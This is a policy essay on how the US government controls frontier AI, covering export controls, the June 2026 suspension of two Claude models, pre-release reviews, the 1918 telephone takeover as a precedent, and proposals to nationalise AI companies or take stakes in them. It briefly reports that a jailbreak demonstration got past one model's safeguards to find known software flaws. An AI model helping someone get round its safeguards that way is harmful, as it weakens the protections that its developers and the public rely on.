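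Tighter controls may also hurt American companies. American Action Forum, a center-right research group, accepts that controls on remote access and AI systems would probably hold back foreign adversaries, but warns that they would limit American innovation. Operators of data centers abroad may buy fewer American chips if they have to investigate their customers each time.

### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

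Until June 2026, the government focused on the chips used to train models and had no working system for deciding who could use the finished models. The administration came to believe it needed one because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities.

Under an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, companies may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a "covered frontier model" before they share it with selected partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public usually gets a model only after those partners do, so the total delay before public release can be longer than 30 days. The government uses a classified test to decide which models are covered.

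Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including its own employees. Fable was the public version of Mythos, with safeguards against misuse. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. It shut off both models for everyone.

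The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that someone had shown officials a "jailbreak," a way around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

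Anthropic wanted its product back, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. But if Anthropic described the demonstration correctly, the order did little to keep the ability it showed from anyone, because a competitor also offered it. Officials dealing with supercomputers would have recognized this as a problem of availability, although in this case the competitor was also American.

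The government relaxed the ban in stages. It first allowed approved organizations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that neither model needed a license any longer, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Access returned on July 1.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

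### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's theory has three parts. First, export law lets the department "inform" a company by private letter that a particular transaction needs a license, without writing a general rule. Just Security reports that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China. Second, the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Third, the department treated using a model as receiving technology, even though the user never gets the weights.

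The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order badly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the regulation covers a defined set of countries, but the order applied to foreigners from any country. So a British engineer at Anthropic lost access under a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence. The letter also did not explain how either model would help military intelligence in those countries.

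The department's own past position is another difficulty. According to Wiley, BIS had long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server if they cannot download it. People use Claude in much the same way. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act because existing law did not clearly cover remote use, and in 2024 some lawmakers had proposed a separate bill to give BIS authority over exports of AI systems.

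The department could reply that AI models differ from ordinary software. A foreign intelligence agency can use a model to find a way into a network without ever holding the weights, so a rule that protects only the weights would not prevent this. That is a good reason to change the law, but it is less clear that existing law allowed the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented. The government lifted the controls before a court could rule on the theory.

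### A voluntary system or a license?

The June order says it does not create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government created one anyway. It says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that after watching the government shut down a competitor's product, a company will not feel free to refuse a request.

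The timing supports this. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable to most customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, clearly did not want the limited release, which he called "bad news." Anthropic's sales show that a company can survive without federal contracts, but it cannot survive without permission to sell its best product.

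Caution is also warranted because the Center for American Progress is a liberal group that strongly opposes this administration, and its evidence covers two companies over about a month. OpenAI may have cooperated because it thought a short delay was reasonable. Even the Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with court review. Anthropic likewise said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

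The word "licensing" makes the system sound more orderly than it is, because an applicant for an ordinary license can read the requirements and appeal a refusal. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the June order relies on broad presidential discretion and avoids both ordinary rulemaking and accountability. An AI company may not know what standard it has to meet, or whether its competitors have to meet the same one.

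The administration reportedly completed the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center's analysis, so the two are not independent. Some secrecy is easy to justify, since publishing a test for dangerous hacking abilities could help attackers. It is harder to justify withholding which companies have agreed to take part or how long the government can delay a release.

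### Why an export control stopped sales at home

Earlier export controls did not restrict sales within the United States. Software companies, for example, could still sell strong encryption to Americans. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) describes the 2022 chip rules as an attempt to protect a few important technologies while letting other trade with China continue. The June order, in contrast, cut off all customers of the two models, including Americans.

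This followed from the 90-minute deadline and the way Anthropic sells its models, though the order did not explicitly require it. A company that ships a supercomputer knows the delivery address, but an AI company may know some customers only by an e-mail address and a credit card. With a few months' notice, Anthropic could probably have checked passports and kept serving Americans. That would have avoided some of the damage, but ordinary users would have been asked to prove their nationality.

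Such an order would still do harm inside the United States, even with a nationality check. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who can't easily test or improve a model they can't use.

### Copying, open models and short product lives

Controls on earlier technologies worked best when there were few suppliers, the suppliers' governments agreed on the controls, substitutes were slow to arrive, and officials could check where the goods were. AI models meet these conditions only temporarily. AI chips meet them fairly well, although a smuggler can hide a chip much more easily than a milling machine.

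An AI company that keeps its weights private can stop serving a customer immediately, as Anthropic did. No maker of supercomputers or satellites had that much control after delivery. But a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and export licensing does not prevent theft. In November BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which it had never enforced.

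Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download the weights, and the developer can't recall them once they are published. Khawam (2026) therefore argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Axios (2026) reports in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the White House left open models out of its framework, which relies on developers' cooperation. The US government can delay an American release, but many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the developers of Kimi and Qwen, for example, have no reason to submit theirs.

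The law may also protect American developers who publish their weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, says the Court has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

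The value of a delay depends on how far the American model is ahead. If a comparable Chinese model will be free to download in six months, withholding the American one gains at most six months. Satellite controls lasted for years after foreign buyers had found other suppliers, but a control on one AI model may become pointless while officials are still debating it. The delay also costs the company money. If a model leads the market for only six months, a 30-day review takes up about a sixth of that time.

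A delay of six months, or even 30 days, can be useful if defenders use it well, for example to repair important software, as Anthropic intended when it restricted Mythos Preview. A short delay would do much less against a danger that nobody can fix, such as a model that helps people design weapons.

Running a model with published weights still requires chips. A small group of hackers may need only a few, but a government that wants thousands of AI agents working at once needs a large data center. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely China uses a model even after its weights are published, as long as Chinese companies can't rent, smuggle or make enough chips.

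## Nationalization, from the 1918 telephone takeover to AI

The government can restrict AI chips and delay model releases without owning an AI company. It went much further with the telephone industry in 1918, when it took control of the country's telephone and telegraph networks at midnight on July 31 and kept them for exactly a year. That takeover is the closest American precedent for nationalizing an AI company.

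### A takeover without an emergency

In most countries the post office ran the telephones. Albert Burleson, President Woodrow Wilson's postmaster general, wanted the same arrangement in the United States. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) traces his campaign to 1913, well before the country entered the First World War. A bill for permanent government operation made no progress in early 1918.

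The war gave Burleson a better argument. Telegraph workers were threatening to strike because Western Union would not accept a union. On July 2, Burleson and the secretaries of war and the navy told a House committee that a strike would damage the war effort and that military secrets might reach the enemy over private wires. The committee heard no other witnesses. By the time the Senate took up the bill, the union had called off its strike, and supporters asked for the power only in case the president needed it. Wilson promised to use it only if telegraph workers struck. The House passed the resolution 222 to 4. Wilson signed it on July 16 and proclaimed the takeover six days later, even though the strike had been called off.

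The resolution, which the Telephone Museum reproduces, let the president take possession of any telephone, telegraph, cable or radio system whenever he considered it necessary for national security. It required just compensation for the owners, and the power ended once a peace treaty was ratified. Congress added the time limit because many members suspected that Burleson wanted to keep the networks permanently.

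### AT&T under the Post Office

The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network. Burleson set up a control board of himself, two postal officials and a former congressman, David Lewis, who had long supported public ownership. Then he summoned Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, to Washington. Vail felt helpless, and newspapers speculated that Burleson would fire him. Instead the two men got on so well that Burleson came to treat Vail as a confidential adviser.

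On August 1 Burleson ordered all telephone and telegraph employees to keep doing the same jobs for the same bosses. In December he handed operations to a board of four industry executives, two of them from AT&T.

The contract he approved in October removed most of AT&T's financial risk. The government guaranteed the company's usual dividend of $8 a share, paid its taxes, and protected it from injury claims. It also allowed 5.72 percent a year for depreciation, which Janson and Yoo consider fairly generous. It is unclear whether AT&T had wanted the takeover. According to company legend, Vail had suggested it to Wilson, but AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury later testified that he had tried to get into the hearings but Congress had not let him.

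Burleson believed in a single national system as strongly as Vail did. In 1913, under antitrust pressure, AT&T had promised to stop buying direct competitors, but Burleson told competing telephone companies to draw up merger plans and approved 34 mergers. When the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its Atlantic cables with Western Union's, he removed its management. Before he returned the networks, he asked Congress to let telephone companies merge with a federal regulator's approval, and Congress did so in 1921.

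AT&T's share of the country's telephones rose from about half in 1907 to 80 percent in 1934. Janson and Yoo argue that Burleson was a significant cause. He probably did increase AT&T's share, but 34 mergers can explain only part of such a large change, and AT&T had stopped losing share several years before the war.

### Higher rates and a strike

Many people had supported government ownership because they expected lower prices from an owner that did not need a profit. Within a month, Burleson introduced a charge of $5 to $15 for installing a telephone, which AT&T had wanted for years. He justified it as a way to save labor and materials for the war. After the armistice he reduced the charge to $3.50 but did not end it. He then raised long-distance rates by 20 percent in January 1919 and approved higher local rates in March. Together the increases totaled roughly $50 million.

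State regulators, who normally set local rates, won court orders in ten states blocking some of the increases. The Supreme Court overturned those orders in June, eight to one.

Workers did no better than customers. Burleson thought government employees should not belong to outside organizations, and he refused to let them strike. In April 1919 telephone operators struck across much of New England. Burleson told Wilson that giving operators everywhere what the union demanded in Boston would cost the Bell System nearly $40 million a year, and that giving in would encourage more strikes.

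Even with the higher rates, the networks lost money, and under the contracts the government had to cover the loss. It owed AT&T $13 million, of which the company forgave $4 million to settle quickly. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) calculates that the payment to AT&T equaled 13 percent of the company's other income for 1919. The two accounts disagree about how much the smaller companies received, but the total bill was between $13 million and $15 million.

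### Why the networks went back

Burleson did not want to return the networks. On November 29, 1918, eighteen days after the armistice, he completed a statement on the takeover. In his covering letter to the president, *AS Burleson to Woodrow Wilson*, he explained that the statement gave reasons for government ownership.

By the following summer he had almost no allies. Customers resented the higher rates, state regulators wanted their powers back, and the head of a telegraph employees' association told Congress that his members preferred private employers. Some people also accused the government of censorship. AT&T had got its rate increases and now lobbied for the return of its property. The war had been the only legal basis for the takeover, and it was over. Congress voted to return the networks at the end of July 1919 but let the higher rates stay in force for up to four more months.

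AT&T also needed money to grow. Kingsbury told Congress that each new telephone required about $150 of investment and that the company had installed 168,000 in the first three months of 1919. Those telephones would have cost about $25 million, nearly twice what the government owed AT&T for its losses over the whole year. A private company could raise this money by selling shares, but a government department had to rely on taxes, borrowing or still higher rates.

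The 1918 takeover is weak evidence about public management, because AT&T's own executives did most of the managing. Costs would also have gone up under any owner, since wages had risen by about half during the war and the price of copper had doubled at its peak. The takeover is better evidence about who benefits when a government takes over a business it does not understand, because AT&T came out with higher rates, a guaranteed dividend and fewer competitors.

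Janson and Yoo conclude that government operation of a network works best when the technology is stable, the risks are well understood, and the service needs little new investment. Frontier AI fails all three conditions much more clearly than the telephone did in 1918.

### Seizing a company today

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, even in wartime. During the First World War, the secretary of war requisitioned electricity generated at Niagara Falls, which deprived a paper company of water it had a right to use. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1931 that the government had to pay for the water. But in a 1923 case, the court awarded nothing to a buyer whose contract for low-priced steel became worthless when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. AI companies rent much of their computing power,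 and it is unclear whether a tenant would have a claim if the government seized a data center.

The government also has to actually interfere with a company's business before it owes compensation. In the US Supreme Court's *Marion & Rye Valley Ry. Co. v. United States* (1926), a small railroad sought payment because the president's wartime proclamation had covered all railroads. The court refused because federal officials had never interfered with how the company ran its trains. An AI company that the government formally took over but did not interfere with might also receive no compensation.

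If the government took over an AI company, it would probably have to pay for the model weights too, since the Supreme Court decided in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that a half stake in the largest American AI businesses would be worth $7 trillion. On that estimate, buying them outright would cost $14 trillion, about twice what the federal government spends in a year.

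Besides compensating owners, the president needs legal authority to seize anything. Congress gave Wilson that authority in 1918. In *Dakota Cent. Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the US Supreme Court held that courts could not review whether conditions had justified the takeover or whether Wilson's motives were proper. President Truman had no such law to rely on when he ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, hours before a strike that he thought would endanger troops in Korea. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3.

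Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the steel case set out what has become the standard test of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labor disputes but decided against it, so Truman's power was at its weakest.

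An attempt to seize an AI company would raise the same question, because the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property has lapsed. A president could perhaps use the Act's remaining powers to direct scarce computing power to a government project for a time, which would achieve part of what a seizure would. The Act is much harder to interpret as a power to take over a company.

Two other laws come closer. The Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for "articles or materials" for the armed forces. The Communications Act lets the president take control of wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. Both require compensation. Congress wrote them with factories and telephone exchanges in mind, so a court would have to read either one very broadly to cover training an AI model. Only a new law would give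 a president clear authority to take over an AI company.

### The technology the state kept

Congress did pass such a law for nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of all the country's enriched uranium and plutonium and nearly all the plants that could make them. The act also banned patents on nuclear weapons and made information about nuclear weapons and fuel secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. Congress first let private companies own reactors, under license, in 1954, and nuclear fuel in 1964.

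The state could keep this technology because the Army had paid for the bomb project, which cost about $2 billion, and already owned the factories. No shareholders needed compensation, and no ordinary customers depended on the product. Even then, the commission left most of the work to companies it hired to run its plants and laboratories, such as AT&T at Sandia.

The monopoly also depended on a scarce material, because a country that knew how a bomb worked still needed enormous plants to make the fuel. Secrecy alone was much less effective. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, three years after the Act, with help from spies. Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium, but private companies already own millions of them. Much of the basic research behind AI models is public, and a thief can carry a finished model on a few disks.

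A secrecy law for AI like the one for nuclear weapons would also raise a free-speech problem that the courts never resolved. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the government could treat private research as secret from the moment it is created.

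### Control without ownership

Proposals and predictions for AI companies range from tighter supervision to seizure without payment. Soft nationalization is at the mild end. The government could put inspectors in AI companies' offices, require its approval for their customers or their largest training runs, and demand seats on their boards. All of this has been done in other industries. Federal inspectors work full time at nuclear power plants. In 2008 the government took charge of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, although private investors still held shares.

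People who expect this outcome argue that full nationalization would be too expensive, too difficult in court and too likely to slow the companies down, and that the government can get what it needs without it. The 2026 contract dispute and that summer's release controls fit this prediction well. The idea is useful as a description, but it is hard to test as a prediction because nobody has said how much control counts as nationalization, so almost any new regulation would fit it.

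### Shares for the government

The government can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants it had already awarded Intel for building chip factories and secure military chips. The government got no seat on the board and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gave up majority control of its factories, which gave it some influence over that decision.

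On June 5, 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Anthropic was not taking part. In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) summarized a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had suggested that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its shares to a federal fund.

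Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may offer the government a stake because they want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. The suspicion is reasonable, because a stake would give officials a financial reason not to delay a dangerous model. If the government owned 5 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, and the delay cut the company's value by a fifth, the public fund would lose $10 billion.

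Senator Sanders wants a much larger share. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a one-time 50 percent tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock. According to Fortune (2026), it would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI operations. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress. The commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt Americans. The fund would pay out 5 percent a year, or about $350 billion, a little more than $1,000 per person.

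The bill calls the transfer a tax, which is meant to avoid the $7 trillion cost of buying the shares. The companies would surely argue in court that taking half of their stock is a seizure, whatever Congress calls it. Vice President JD Vance says Trump also supports some form of public stake, but Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vance dislikes the idea of handing out cash.

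### A national project, national laboratories or confiscation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would be running a project to build superintelligent AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought it might be a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud companies that supply their computing power, though people often compare it to the wartime atomic bomb project. The companies might join more or less voluntarily. The most important researchers would move to a secure site, and the government would control the result whether or not it owned the companies. He expected officials to act once they understood how powerful the technology was. By late 2026 they took it more seriously, but they had chosen contracts, reviews and export rules over a single project.

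In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) would nationalize the companies only after they fail, then split each in two. The part that develops models would become a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the data centers would operate like a public water or electricity utility. Investors and executives would get no special payout, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

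Buying a bankrupt company would solve most of the compensation problem. But in late 2026 bankruptcy looked unlikely for at least one of the two companies, Anthropic, which had growing sales and plenty of cash. If investors did abandon these companies, the government would also have to decide whether to take on their computing bills. Anthropic's commitments alone, about $800 billion over several years, are four times the annual federal research budget that Schneier and Sanders cite.

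The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that AI is a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few very rich men, and that the public should take it from them immediately as a matter of sovereignty. He suggests offering the owners "$20 and bus fare." He proposes using the Defense Production Act, but its requisition power has lapsed and required compensation when it was in force. His plan would therefore need both a new law and a way around the Fifth Amendment, though he is writing mainly to persuade the American left to think about expropriation.

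### The case against ownership

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, opposes all of these plans, including small ownership stakes. Thierer argues that an industry learns which ideas work through competition between companies. If the government owned part of the industry, he says, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support. He also worries about free speech, and says that ordinary taxes and regulations could address the concerns behind these plans.

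The history of the telephone supports his main point. Burleson thought competition was wasteful and used his year in charge to reduce it. European governments that owned both telegraphs and telephones held back the telephone to protect their investment in the telegraph. A government that had spent heavily on one kind of AI model might be just as slow to accept a better one.

A 5 percent stake and complete ownership would have very different effects, though Thierer treats them as versions of the same mistake. Intel still competes for customers and chooses its own designs. The greater danger in a small stake is that officials might steer contracts or permits to companies in which the government owns shares.

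### What the state would get

If Congress passed a law and provided the money to take over a leading AI company, the government would acquire its model weights, its contracts for computing power and any data centers it owned, but it could not acquire the staff. The assets would lose value at very different speeds.

| Asset | How long it stays valuable | Main difficulty for a new owner |
|---|---|---|
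| Telephone lines and exchanges in 1918 | About 17 years, at the contract's depreciation rate | Paying for growth |
| AI servers | Five or six years, in cloud companies' accounts | Other companies own many of them |
| Weights of a leading model | Months, until a better model appears | Training the next model |
| Researchers' knowledge | As long as they stay and keep working on the problem | They can resign |

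Most of the telephone system's value was in wires, poles, switchboards and buildings. Even if Burleson had learned almost nothing about telephones during his year in charge, most of the equipment would still have worked at the end of it.

A government that seized an AI company's weights would have a very useful model, but it would soon fall behind. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of one of these companies, thinks a seized model would no longer be among the best within three months. He put the American lead over Chinese companies at about seven months in early 2026. If a takeover delayed the next American models by that long, it would erase the lead the government was trying to control. The loss would be smaller if the government seized only one company and its American competitors carried on as before.

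An older model would still be valuable for some purposes. jhallard points out that the military often cares more about reliability than about having the latest version. A government could rely on the same model for years to sort documents. An older model would be less useful for finding software flaws before a foreign government did, since that depends on having a better model than the other side.

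Data centers are the part of the AI industry most like a telephone network. They are large, expensive and impossible to move quickly, and a new owner could keep them running with ordinary technical staff. They would also be useful to whoever trained the next model. But to get most of the computing power an AI company uses, the government would also have to take over parts of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, including data centers that banks, hospitals and shops use.

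### Would the researchers stay?

In 1918 telephone employees received an order to keep working, and almost all of them did. The government can't order AI researchers to do the same, because the Constitution forbids forced labor. California also does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. jhallard adds that many leading researchers are already rich and chose their employers partly because of their beliefs about how to develop AI, so they can afford to leave.

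In his imagined takeover, employees stay at first, but they stop working late, write more memos to protect themselves, and take twice as long to deliver what the government asked for. Then three or four important people leave, their managers spend months reorganizing, and investors and customers lose confidence. By the time the government has full control, the company is no longer a leader. He acknowledges that this is a thought experiment. Nobody has tried it, and as a former employee he may overestimate how much depends on people like himself.

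Some historical evidence supports his view. The Navy's codebreaking engineers turned down civil service jobs in 1945, and Schneier and Sanders's plan to put researchers on civil service pay would invite the same response. The atomic commission avoided this problem by employing its scientists through contractors, which could pay more than the government.

Researchers' choices would also depend on how many companies the government took. If it seized only Anthropic, they could go to OpenAI or Google. If it seized every leading company, they would have to work for the government, move abroad or leave the field. Officials could make government work more attractive through visas and security clearances, since many researchers are not US citizens. Some would stay willingly if they thought the country was in danger, as physicists did during the Second World War.

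The staff may also become less important. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard thinks a company that now depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers might later depend on 15 executives. The government is used to dealing with executives, and it can replace a board or threaten a manager with prosecution much more easily than it can make a reluctant scientist do good research. A seizure that would fail today might therefore work in a few years, which gives the government a reason to wait.

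### Who would check the state?

Some people favor public ownership because AI companies answer only to their investors. A government that owned the only frontier models would answer to voters, at least in principle. But it could use those models for surveillance or to influence elections, and no private company would have an equally good model to detect this or defend against it. Employees could refuse an order or talk to reporters, unless automation had left very few of them. Secrecy rules would keep most other people from knowing what the models did.

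The courts might do little to restrain the government in a crisis. In 1919 the Supreme Court declined to examine Wilson's reasons for taking over the telephones, even though the fighting had stopped by then. Congress supervised the Atomic Energy Commission through a powerful joint committee, but the committee generally shared the commission's enthusiasm for atomic energy. The commission played down the dangers of radioactive fallout from its bomb tests. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because it was both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. A government that owned AI companies and decided whether their models were safe to release would have the same conflict of interest.

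Sitaraman and Pascal, writing for a policy center at Vanderbilt University, want a public AI system alongside the private companies. This would avoid the largest drawbacks of seizing those companies, because the government would pay no compensation to shareholders and private researchers could stay where they were. Outsiders could also compare public models with private ones. A public laboratory would still have to compete for researchers and chips. Its models would probably be somewhat behind the best, but much government work would not need the best models.

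Their plan would also weaken one limit on military use of AI, because a government laboratory could do work that every private supplier had refused. Congress would have to decide in advance what such a laboratory may not do, and ensure that someone with access to its secret work could report a violation.
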